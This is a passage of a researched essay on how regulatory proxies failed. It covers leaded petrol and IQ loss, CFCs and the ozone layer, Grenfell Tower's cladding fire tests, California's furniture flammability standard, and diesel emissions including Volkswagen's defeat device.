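*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost because of lead. National surveys have measured lead in blood only since the 1970s, so for people born earlier the researchers used census data and records of leaded petrol use going back to 1940 (Los Angeles Times, *Half of U.S. adults were exposed to harmful lead levels as kids*, 2022). They then calculated the IQ loss from each age group's estimated blood lead.

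More than 170 million Americans, over half the population, had probably exceeded 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in early childhood. That was the official American threshold for concern at the time of the estimate, and one-sixteenth of the level below which Kehoe had held that adults were safe. McFarland and colleagues put the total loss at 824,097,690 IQ points, or 2.6 per person, according to HealthDay's *Many U.S. Adults Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022). The loss varied widely between generations. In a later study of mental health, the same researchers found that practically everyone born in the 1960s and 1970s had breathed harmful amounts of lead from exhaust, according to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024).

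Such a method can't support anything near nine digits of precision. The figure also includes lead from sources other than petrol, such as old paint and water pipes. But petrol's share was large. Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as they switched to unleaded fuel.

Global estimates of deaths vary more. The 2019 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project that assigns deaths to causes, attributed about 0.9 million deaths a year to lead, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Nearly all were from heart disease and stroke, and *Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019* puts those deaths at 0.85 million, with a range from 0.52 to 1.21 million. The 2021 round raised the total to more than 1.5 million, and *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* describes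 the latest estimates as substantially higher than earlier ones. People's exposure cannot have grown that much in two years, so most of the increase must come from changes in method. World Bank economists, who included ways lead harms the heart other than by raising blood pressure, estimated 5.5 million deaths for 2019.

Much of today's lead exposure comes from battery recycling, paint, cookware and other sources, so none of these totals measures the deaths due to petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, but some small aircraft still burn it.

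### What a trial of leaded petrol could have shown

It would have been unethical to expose children to lead on purpose. But Ethyl first sold leaded petrol in only a few places, and health officials could have limited sales to those places while they compared towns with and without it. Chemists could already measure lead in excreta, as in the 1925 study, and American schools were giving intelligence tests to large numbers of children.

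Such a comparison need not have been enormous. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.6 points, at the usual 5% level of significance, a simple study needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 2.6)² ≈ 520

children in each group. In practice it would have needed more, since towns also differ in their schools, wealth and house paint, and researchers would have had to test many towns before and after sales began.

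A trial in the 1920s would still have understated the danger. With so few cars on the road, children would have taken in much less lead than their grandchildren did, and the resulting difference in IQ might have been too small to detect. It would have been more useful to measure the lead in people's bodies every few years as sales grew, and to agree beforehand on a limit at which sales would stop. The extra lead found in garage workers in 1925 was a first measurement of this kind. Together with Hamilton's knowledge that lead accumulates, it was a reason to keep measuring, which would have cost very little.

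Researchers eventually found lead's effect on children using simple methods, most of which had existed for decades. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth from schoolchildren near Boston and found that those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least.

### Why CFCs looked safe

Household refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride as the refrigerant. All three are poisonous, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn. Methyl chloride leaks killed several people in Chicago at the end of the decade. A refrigerant that neither burned nor poisoned anyone would clearly save lives, and Midgley's team found one in dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. In 1930 he demonstrated it to fellow chemists by inhaling the gas and breathing it out over a candle, which put out the flame.

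The demonstration covered the two known dangers of refrigerants, and CFC-12 was safer on both counts. Unlike lead, CFC-12 faced no campaign by toxicologists. CFCs hardly react with anything, which is why CFC-12 was safer and why manufacturers later put CFCs into spray cans, foam and air conditioning.

That stability was also the cause of the harm. A gas that does not react or dissolve in rain stays in the air, and CFC-12 lasts for about a century. Winds gradually carry it up to the stratosphere, the layer that begins some 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. Most of the atmosphere's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule, is there. Ultraviolet light at that height is strong enough to break CFC molecules and release chlorine atoms, which react as follows:

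Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react again. This turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it, so a trace of CFC can do a lot of damage.

### From prediction to ozone hole

No one could have detected CFCs in the open air in 1930. James Lovelock, a British scientist, invented a detector that was sensitive enough in 1957 and took one to sea in 1971. He found CFCs all along the Atlantic, at levels that roughly matched the total amount industry had ever released. In 1973 he wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

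In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where CFCs would end up. The gases would break down only under ultraviolet light in the stratosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone. The two chemists estimated that if releases continued at the same rate, the world would eventually lose between 7% and 13% of its ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but production continued. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, which was the same rule Kehoe had applied to leaded petrol.

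Molina and Rowland had predicted a slow, worldwide loss of ozone, mostly high in the stratosphere, rather than a hole over Antarctica. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. NASA's software had flagged very low satellite readings as possible errors, and scientists there were still checking them when the report appeared.

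The missing piece was cloud chemistry, which Susan Solomon and others proposed only in 1986, after the ozone hole had appeared. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over Antarctica in winter, and the air grows cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that sunlight readily breaks apart, so ozone levels fall sharply when the sun returns in spring.

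### What a trial of CFCs could have shown

A trial of CFC-12 in 1930 would have placed animals or volunteers in a room with the gas and watched for illness. Breathing the gas in ordinary amounts does no harm, so neither this trial nor any other that looked at the people who used CFCs would have found harm, however many subjects it had or however long it ran. The study of 252 men had little chance of finding harm from lead, but a better study could have improved that chance.

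Selling CFCs in only a few towns would not have revealed the harm either. Lead falls near the road where a car emits it, so towns with and without leaded petrol can be compared, but CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, which leaves no unexposed group. The people under the thinnest ozone may never have used a product containing CFCs.

The useful question for chemists in 1930 was what eventually breaks CFCs down, since they already knew that the gases were extremely stable. Without an answer, they could at least have concluded that CFCs would accumulate in the air. That would have been a reason to monitor the air but not to ban CFCs, because chemists knew of no way the accumulated gases could hurt anyone, and a ban would have left people with toxic methyl chloride in their kitchen refrigerators. But monitoring was impossible before Lovelock invented his detector, and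 chemists did not yet know about the chlorine reactions that made CFCs harmful.

By 1974, however, scientists had a mechanism they could test without experimenting on people, first by timing the reactions in the laboratory and then by measuring chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) in the stratosphere. In September 1987, measurements from a NASA research aircraft flying into the ozone hole settled the matter by showing that ozone dropped sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose.

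The harm to people from CFCs is harder to count than the harm from lead. Instruments measured the loss of ozone directly, and more ultraviolet light certainly causes more skin cancer and cataracts. But nobody can tell which cases CFCs caused, so estimates of the number come from models.

### The treaty and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987, before most scientists had seen the aircraft's results. Every country has since ratified it. By November 2026 its members had phased out 99.5% of these substances, according to a summary by the Ozone Secretariat.

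The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

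The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery, because weather also affects it. In 2025 the ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). A year later, a powerful polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, quotes an estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recovery from weather by looking for the pattern of change that falling chlorine should produce.

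The treaty lets companies make unlimited amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals for use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Experts in the 1990s had estimated that well-run plants leaked only 0.5% of what they produced, and they expected such production to shrink. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical leak at 3.6% (2.5% in production, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% in use). Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Measurements of the air revealed the error because they showed far more carbon tetrachloride, one of the main feedstocks, than reported production could explain.

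If the leaks continue, Reimann and colleagues expect chlorine over the middle latitudes to return to its 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. The expected date had already moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment, though the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes part of that change to revised modelling.

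The substitutes for CFCs caused another harm that the objective had left out. Hydrofluorocarbons contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them back as well. Manufacturers are replacing them with compounds that warm the climate much less, but they make some of these from carbon tetrachloride, which leaks and destroys ozone.

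## How did fire tests pass materials that proved dangerous in use?

Engineers can test how a building material burns by putting up a wall and lighting a fire under it. Britain relied on fire tests to decide what could go on the outside of tall buildings, and California had a fire test for the foam in sofas. In both places, products harmed people even though they met the standard, or their makers said they did.

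Grenfell Tower was a 67-metre concrete block of flats in west London, finished in 1974. Its floors and walls could contain a fire in the flat where it began, so the standing advice to residents of other flats was to stay put. Just before one in the morning on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a kitchen on the fourth floor. It spread into the cladding, which contractors had finished installing about a year earlier, then up to the roof and around the building. The fire killed 72 people.

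### The insulation target

The cladding was part of a refurbishment meant to make the flats warmer, cut the energy needed to heat them and improve the look of the tower. Campbell notes in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire* that the thermal performance of the old walls was five times worse than the regulations allowed for a new flat. Engineers measure heat loss through a wall by its U-value, the number of watts that pass through each square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. Max Fordham, the project's engineering firm, chose a target of 0.15. Official guidance asked for only 0.30 in a refurbished wall, but the firm expected standards to tighten.

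The target largely decided the material. An insulating layer of thickness d and conductivity λ adds d/λ to a wall's resistance to heat, and the U-value is one divided by the total resistance. If the old wall had a U-value of about 1.5, the thickness needed was

d = λ × (1/0.15 − 1/1.5) = 6λ.

For plastic foam, with λ at about 0.021, that comes to 13 centimetres. For mineral wool, which does not burn, λ is nearer 0.035, so the layer would have to be 21 centimetres thick. A real wall would need thicker insulation than either figure, because heat also leaks through the metal brackets. Max Fordham maintained that only foam could reach the target at a realistic thickness. About 95% of the insulation was Celotex's RS5000 foam board and the rest was Kingspan's K15, both of which can burn.

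The outer panels kept the rain off and gave the tower its finish, but provided almost no insulation. Each was made of aluminium composite material (ACM), with 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two sheets of aluminium half a millimetre thick. The architects had first planned to use zinc, and switching to ACM saved nearly £300,000. *Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), the final findings of the public inquiry, identifies the polyethylene as the principal reason the flames spread so fast. In experiments at Edinburgh University, ACM panels burned completely even with mineral wool behind them, because any insulation kept the heat in. A safer insulation alone would therefore not have made the wall safe.

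### Class 0

The building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Most designers worked from the government's guidance, Approved Document B, which defined this goal in terms of test results. Above 18 metres, the surface of the wall had to have a British Class 0 or European Class B rating. Two small-scale laboratory tests were enough to give a product a Class 0 rating.

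The first measures heat. A technician clamps a sample 225 mm square over the mouth of a small furnace, so that only its front face is heated, and records the temperature in the chimney for 20 minutes. The score compares the readings with those from a board that does not burn:

I = Σ (T(sample) − T(board)) / 10t,

where t is the time of each reading in minutes. Dividing by t gives most weight to heat released early. The total must not exceed 12, and the first three minutes must not contribute more than 6. In the second test, the technician stands a strip of the product at right angles to a hot panel, lights the near end and records how far flame travels sideways in ten minutes.

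These tests make sense for the inside of a room. If a waste bin catches fire, the wallpaper and panelling should not speed up the fire in its first few minutes, and Class 0 was a rating for such linings. On the outside of a tall building, the danger is a fully developed fire that comes out of a window and heats the wall above it. Anthony Burd, a former official responsible for the guidance, could not tell the inquiry why anyone had thought the rating suitable for outside walls.

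Both tests particularly favoured ACM because the apparatus covers the edges of the sample, so flame meets only aluminium. The plastic behind it can melt and run away without catching fire. Moore-Bick and colleagues point out that if the metal skin survives, nothing in the result shows that the product contains combustible material.

An older version of the rule would have excluded the panels. When Class 0 entered the Building Regulations in 1965, a product with a combustible core qualified only if its exposed face had at least an eighth of an inch (3.2 mm) of non-combustible material. The skins at Grenfell were less than a sixth as thick. Officials dropped that provision in 1972 and relied on test scores instead. In 1985 they also dropped the explicit instruction to test a surface together with whatever was bonded to it. The guidance did restrict insulation in tall buildings to materials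 of "limited combustibility", but the inquiry concluded that this wording did not cover the core of a panel. Neither the surface rule nor the insulation rule therefore restricted the polyethylene core itself.

### The warnings and the 2001 test

In 1991 a fire spread up all eleven storeys of Knowsley Heights, a tower block near Liverpool with Class 0 plastic cladding. Everyone escaped. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated and blamed the lack of barriers in the gap behind the panels. Its investigators probably thought Class 0 meant non-combustible.

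Three years later Raymond Connolly of BRE built ten cladding systems on a nine-metre-high rig and set fire to them. He expected one plastic sheet to limit the fire because it was rated Class 0, but the flames reached roof level within 15 minutes. He reported that the small-scale tests did not reflect the hazard of a whole wall. After a fatal cladding fire in Scotland in 1999, a parliamentary committee recommended that cladding should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. It added that the government should not wait for a serious fire with many deaths before acting. The government kept Class 0 in the guidance and added the full-scale test as an alternative.

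BRE then ran tests for the government in 2001 and 2002. It bought eleven products sold as Class 0, and only four achieved the rating. One of the four was an ACM panel with a polyethylene core. In a full-scale test in 2001, a wall clad in these panels exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test rig. Staff put the fire out within six minutes.

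The same product had passed the small tests and failed the large one about as badly as possible. In its September 2002 report to the government, BRE said only that the use of Class 0 in the guidance might need further consideration. Nobody published the results, warned the industry or found out how many buildings had such panels. Two of the officials involved later said they had believed that ACM on a tall building would break the regulations, although one accepted that the guidance appeared to allow it. Moore-Bick and colleagues found no evidence of a decision to suppress the test. They think officials shelved the results, forgot them and still did not remember them in the weeks after Grenfell.

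This failure differed from that of the 1925 study of leaded petrol, which had little chance of detecting harm. The 2001 test needed only one wall and a pile of softwood, and it detected the danger almost at once.

### BS 8414, a test of one wall

The large test became a British Standard, BS 8414. The sponsor builds a wall at least eight metres high with a second, narrower wall at right angles to it. A stack of timber burns for half an hour, at up to three megawatts, in an opening two metres square at the bottom. Instruments measure the temperature five metres above the opening and at a lower level. Under separate criteria called BR 135, the wall fails if the temperature at the upper instruments rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within 15 minutes of the fire reaching the lower ones.

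BS 8414 burns panels, insulation, gaps and barriers together, which makes it a much better proxy for a real wall fire than Class 0. But a pass applies only to the exact combination tested. Changing the panel in front of a foam board may let in flames that the old panel kept out, so no single product can pass BS 8414, and a result for one wall is little guide to how another will perform. The rig also has no windows, which is where the fire at Grenfell got into the cladding. Moore-Bick and colleagues had the impression that BRE and the government had settled the pass mark by discussion, without specific data or calculations. A wall could meet that mark and still spread fire between flats too quickly for residents to stay put safely.

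Many in the industry nevertheless treated a pass as proof that a building complied. The Building Act encouraged this because it let anyone taken to court cite having followed the guidance in their defence, but gave designers no such protection for considering whether the actual wall would burn.

The project team never tested Grenfell's combination of panels and foam under BS 8414. In July 2017 the government tested polyethylene-cored ACM with the same type of foam behind it, and staff had to stop the test in under nine minutes. A suitable test had therefore existed all along, but the rules let people rely on a weaker test or on results from a different wall.

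### What the manufacturers did with their results

Arconic, which made the panels, sold them as flat sheets. A fabricator could rivet them in place or score and fold them into shallow trays, called cassettes, which hang on hidden rails. Folding the panels into cassettes, as was done for Grenfell Tower, exposes more of the core. Apps reports in *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* that in European tests in 2004 the riveted panels were rated B, while the cassettes burned so violently that they could not be classified. Arconic called the cassette result "rogue", did not repeat the test, and marketed the panels as a B.

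In January 2008 the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, stated that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. Its certificate showed both ways of fixing them, but Arconic had not told the Board about the cassette test. Arconic had a Class 0 result from 1997, but Moore-Bick and colleagues found that it was for an earlier product with a different core and coating. Further tests in 2013 gave the riveted panels a C and the cassettes an E, and Arconic told its sales staff to stop using the B rating. But in April 2014 it sent the old certificate to the Grenfell team. The company has said that the panels could be used safely with adequate precautions and that others misused them at Grenfell.

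Celotex wanted to sell its foam for tall buildings, which the guidance allowed only if a wall containing the foam passed the large test. The first attempt, in February 2014, failed when the cement-fibre panels in front of the foam cracked. For the second, in May, Celotex used thicker panels and added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in two places, where they shielded the instruments. The wall passed, and the company's marketing did not mention the boards. The manager of BRE's test hall denied knowing about them, but the inquiry concluded that he did. Celotex has since repeated the test without the boards and passed. This counts in favour of using the foam behind cement-fibre panels, but the repeat did not test it behind polyethylene.

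A wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation passed the BS 8414 fire test in 2005, but the insulation was behind a cement board that nobody would have used on a real tower because it could not withstand the weather. Kingspan changed how it made K15 in 2006, and a wall containing the new version failed the test in 2007. The fire was described in an internal report as a "raging inferno". Kingspan kept that result secret and continued to use the 2005 test to sell K15 for tall buildings until 2020, when it withdrew the claim. It says walls with the current product have passed several tests since the Grenfell fire. K15 made up only a small part of the insulation at Grenfell, but Kingspan's success with it had persuaded Celotex to compete.

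Manufacturers could also game the insulation figures. The standard for foam required them to measure conductivity at least once a day but allowed more frequent measurements. Celotex took several readings and submitted the best (lowest) one. If a firm takes three readings with random errors that follow a bell curve and keeps the lowest, the reported value will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too low. The inquiry treated this as data manipulation, but Campbell calls it "creative compliance" because the standard never required firms to disclose every reading.

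### Proxy failure or fraud?

The inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers for much of what happened, though by law it could not decide whether anyone had committed a crime. The Celotex wall, like Wells Fargo's accounts, met its target only on paper. If a company hides a failed test and uses a successful one to sell the product, the test is hardly to blame, and there is a strong case that Celotex's conduct was something worse than proxy failure.

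The panel tested in 2001, however, earned Class 0 without any cheating that anyone has found, and the guidance would have allowed it on a tower of any height. Even if every manufacturer had published every test, designers could still have bought a Class 0 panel with a polyethylene core and followed the rules. The guidance accepted either Class 0 or Class B, so honestly reporting the cassettes' E rating would not strictly have ruled out a panel with a valid Class 0 rating, although it would surely have put off some buyers.

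The weak tests also encouraged dishonesty, because a rule that depends on how a product performs in one set-up gives its maker a reason to search for a set-up that passes. If the rules had simply required non-combustible walls, a favourable certificate for a polyethylene sheet would have been useless, since polyethylene is combustible however it is riveted. Grenfell therefore involved both a failed proxy and dishonesty. Class 0 was a proxy for fire safety that failed despite good faith, at least until Connolly's results in 1994. After that, the government neglected a known fault and some manufacturers exploited it.

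Campbell, a professor of law at Lancaster University, thinks the inquiry put too much of the blame on private firms. BRE ran the Celotex test and, according to the inquiry's own findings, knew about the boards when it passed the wall. Yet the inquiry described the certifying bodies as victims of unscrupulous manufacturers and suggested better training for their staff. Campbell expects BRE's role to complicate prosecutions, because a company can argue that the official tester took part. He also objects that the inquiry hardly mentions climate policy. In his account, the government set carbon targets and tightened insulation standards to meet them, which created the market for foam on tower blocks, without asking what the foam would do to buildings whose safety depended on concrete walls.

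His first point is sound about BRE but less so about the government, which the inquiry did not treat leniently. It says the fire followed "decades of failure by central government" and others. He has identified a real gap on climate policy, since the inquiry explains little about why Britain was insulating thousands of towers. But the policy explains the foam much better than it explains the panels, which were the main fuel. Panels with a fire-retardant or mineral core would have barely changed the U-value. The insulation target didn't cover fire, as no insulation target does, but the country had a separate fire rule that should have caught the problem.

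The government has since banned ACM with a plain polyethylene core on buildings of any height. It has also banned nearly all combustible materials in the outer walls of residential towers above 18 metres. Campbell cites estimates that between 9,000 and 12,000 buildings over 11 metres tall have dangerous cladding. Repairing them may cost up to £22.4 billion and will take until at least 2035.

The criminal case has moved slowly. Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police said they had given prosecutors their full files and asked for decisions on charges against dozens of people. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud, health and safety offences and misconduct in public office. The Crown Prosecution Service has promised to decide before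 the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027.

### California's furniture standard

A product that had passed a fire test burned at Grenfell. The harm in California came instead from what manufacturers added to their products to pass the test, and these additions probably made little difference to how the products burned.

Polyurethane foam, the usual filling for sofas, burns fast and gives off poisonous smoke. In 1975 California introduced a standard called Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117). One of its tests required a strip of bare foam to withstand a small open flame for twelve seconds. The cheapest way to comply was to add flame-retardant chemicals, often several per cent of the foam's weight. California is such a large market that many manufacturers followed its standard for furniture they sold across the United States.

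The test used bare foam, but the foam in furniture is covered with fabric. In a house, a candle or match lights the cover first, and the burning fabric then exposes the foam to a far larger flame than the one in the test. In 1983 Vytenis Babrauskas, a fire scientist at the US National Bureau of Standards, measured how fiercely whole chairs burned and found no important difference between those with foam that met TB 117 and those with untreated foam. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. Besides, cigarettes cause most deaths in fires that start in upholstered furniture. They smoulder before they produce any flame, and whether a dropped cigarette starts a fire depends heavily on the cover fabric.

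Makers of flame retardants replied by citing a 1988 study, also led by Babrauskas, in which treated products gave people fifteen times as long to escape. The study did show that flame retardants can work, but the treated products contained far more of the chemicals than an ordinary sofa does. Babrauskas told the Chicago Tribune in 2012 that the industry had misused his results. The newspaper also investigated David Heimbach, a burn surgeon who had told Californian legislators about a baby killed by a fire on an untreated cushion, and could not find any such baby. Heimbach had been testifying for a campaign group funded by the three largest manufacturers of flame retardants.

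The chemicals do not bond to the foam, so they escape into house dust, and small children swallow dust when they put their hands in their mouths. Until 2004 the most common one was a mixture called pentaBDE. In 2008 Ami Zota and colleagues reported that Californians had about twice as much of one of its main ingredients in their blood as other Americans. Juleen Lam and colleagues (2017) combined studies that measured this family of chemicals in pregnant women or newborn babies and later tested the children's IQ. They found that children with ten times the exposure had IQs about 3.7 points lower on average (likely range 0.8 to 6.6).

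These studies compared families with higher and lower exposure to the chemicals. Such families may also differ in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than a count of deaths after a fire. Some of the exposure also came from sources other than sofas. Still, the results agree with experiments on animals, and the possible harm must be weighed against a benefit that fire scientists had trouble detecting.

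When the manufacturer withdrew pentaBDE, many furniture makers turned to chlorinated tris. Clothing firms had stopped using it in children's pyjamas in the 1970s, after laboratory tests showed it caused mutations. California listed it as a carcinogen in 2011, while the state's furniture standard was still encouraging people to buy it. The standard set no limit on toxicity, so furniture makers could comply by replacing one chemical with another.

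In 2013 California replaced the open-flame test with one in which a lit cigarette smoulders on a small mock-up of a seat, with the cover and filling together. The new test is closer to real furniture and to the most common cause of death in furniture fires, and manufacturers can usually pass it without flame retardants. Chemtura, which made the chemicals, sued the state, arguing that the law also required protection from open flames, and lost in 2014. The industry's concern was reasonable, because candles and lighters do set fire to sofas and the new test does not cover them, but the old test had given no real protection against them either. The new standard became compulsory in California in 2015, and federal regulators adopted it nationwide in 2021.

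It is hard to tell from fire statistics whether the change has led to more deaths, because families keep sofas for ten years or more, so treated and untreated ones are in use at the same time, and because smoking has declined over the same period. Burning complete sofas of both kinds is a more direct test, as Babrauskas did with chairs thirty years before California changed its rule.

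## How did diesel cars and the Boeing 737 MAX meet their targets and still cause deaths?

Officials must approve the design of a car or airliner before it goes on sale. For decades, European officials approved cars' exhaust emissions using a twenty-minute driving test in a laboratory. Diesel cars that passed emitted several times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of earlier 737s could fly it without simulator training. The American regulator agreed that they could, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

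### Why Europe turned to diesel

In 1997 the European Union promised, under the Kyoto Protocol, to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. The next year European carmakers agreed to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The EU later set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015.

Diesel was the easiest way to get there. A diesel engine works at higher compression than a petrol engine, which makes it more efficient, and it needs about a quarter less fuel for the same journey. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.6 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 2.3 kg for petrol, so the saving per kilometre is smaller than the saving in fuel:

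1 − 0.75 × (2.6 / 2.3) ≈ 15%.

Most European governments already taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Britain tied its annual car tax to carbon dioxide emissions in 2001 and its company car tax in 2002. Diesel's share of new cars in western Europe rose from about 14% in 1990 to more than half by 2011.

Carbon dioxide per kilometre was a reasonable proxy for a car's effect on the climate, but it did not reflect emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when an engine's heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Petrol cars remove most of these gases with a catalyst that does not work in diesel exhaust, which contains too much oxygen. Nitrogen dioxide, one of these gases, aggravates asthma and other lung diseases. In the open air, NOx also helps to form ozone and fine particles, which shorten lives. In 2015, monitoring stations near traffic recorded almost 90% of the European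 readings above the nitrogen dioxide limit, according to *Evaluation of NOx emissions of a retrofitted Euro 5 passenger car*.

Officials knew about this drawback. In 1993 a British government advisory group warned that more diesel cars would harm city air unless their emissions fell, and Britain's company-car tax included a small surcharge on diesels. Governments relied mainly on the Euro emission limits, which lowered the NOx limit for new diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 250 in 2005, 180 in 2009 and 80 in 2014. Petrol cars had stricter limits of 80 milligrams from 2005 and 60 from 2009. Even so, the policy would have done much less damage if diesels had met their limits on the road.

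### Twenty minutes in a laboratory

A technician tested a new model by driving a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. The car covered 11 kilometres, took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h and touched 120 km/h only briefly, in a room kept between 20 and 30°C. The fixed pattern made results comparable between cars, but it also meant that every manufacturer knew exactly which conditions to prepare for.

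The rules let manufacturers test a light version of the car with a fully charged battery and hard tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found that by 2015 new cars emitted about 40% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, up from less than 10% in 2001. Some of the climate benefit measured in the test therefore did not occur on the road.

Manufacturers had the most freedom over NOx in the engine software. To reduce NOx, engineers can feed some exhaust back into the cylinders, which cools the flame but makes soot. They can also store NOx in a trap that needs extra fuel to clean it, or inject a urea solution that the driver has to refill. Each method has a drawback for the driver, and manufacturers gained nothing by running it at full strength outside the test. Many cars recirculated less exhaust when the air was colder than in the laboratory,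 as it is for much of the year in northern Europe. The manufacturers said this protected the engine.

The Euro standards worked much better for soot, because a particle filter works the same way on the road as on test rollers. Harrison and Beddows (2017), in *Efficacy of Recent Emissions Controls on Road Vehicles in Europe*, analysed air measurements from Britain and France. They found that fine particle levels had fallen appreciably since about 2010, which they attributed to filters, while nitrogen dioxide levels had changed little between 1995 and 2015.

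### How a road test caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. It tracked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a laboratory test, the software ran the emission controls properly. At other times it switched to a setting that let the cars emit up to 40 times the American limit.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The ICCT had commissioned the study expecting to show that diesels could be clean, because the United States had stricter limits than Europe. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The technology could work, since a BMW X5 generally stayed within the limit except on a hilly rural route.

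After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that did little. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. It had installed the software in 11 million vehicles, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

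### Estimating the deaths

Anenberg, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions*, estimated how many people died because diesel vehicles emitted more on the road than their limits allowed. They used more than 30 studies of thousands of vehicles to work out what each kind of diesel car, truck and bus actually emitted in 11 large markets. They calculated that in 2015 these vehicles emitted 4.6 million tonnes more NOx than they would have if every one had met its limit on the road.

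A computer model of the atmosphere converted that difference into extra ozone and fine particles in each place. To get from pollution to deaths, the researchers used risks measured in long-term health studies. For ozone, an increase of 10 parts per billion goes with a 4% higher risk of dying from chronic respiratory disease, above a threshold of 33.3. At a concentration X, the relative risk and the share of such deaths due to ozone are

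RR = 1.04^((X − 33.3) / 10) and (RR − 1) / RR.

At 53.3 parts per billion, for example, RR is about 1.08, so ozone accounts for about 7.5% of those deaths. The researchers calculated the deaths for both versions of 2015 and took the difference.

The researchers estimated 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015, with a range of 23,000 to 47,000. The range is too narrow because it reflects uncertainty only in the health risks, not in the emissions. The researchers also assumed that particles formed from NOx are as toxic as other fine particles, which may be wrong, but they left out the direct effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide. *Beyond a One-Time Scandal*, a feature on Europe's diesel problem, links nitrogen dioxide from all sources to an estimated 75,000 premature deaths in Europe in 2012.

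Trucks and buses caused most of the 38,000 deaths from excess diesel NOx. They did more harm than cars everywhere except in the EU, where light vehicles accounted for six in ten of these deaths, according to the ICCT.

### How much of the harm came from cheating?

Volkswagen's software probably caused only a small part of this. *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the software led to 5 to 50 premature deaths in the United States, where few people drive diesel cars, for each year the cars were in use. The toll in Europe was higher because Volkswagen sold far more diesels there. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the cars Volkswagen sold in Germany between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

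Those estimates compare Volkswagen's cars with cars that met the limit on the road, but few rival diesels did. In 2016 the British government tested 37 popular diesel models from various manufacturers and found that their road emissions averaged about six times the limit. It reported no sign of software like Volkswagen's in other makes. If Volkswagen had copied its rivals instead of cheating, its European cars might have been nearly as dirty. Anenberg and colleagues blamed the excess emissions mainly on weak test procedures that legally permitted them.

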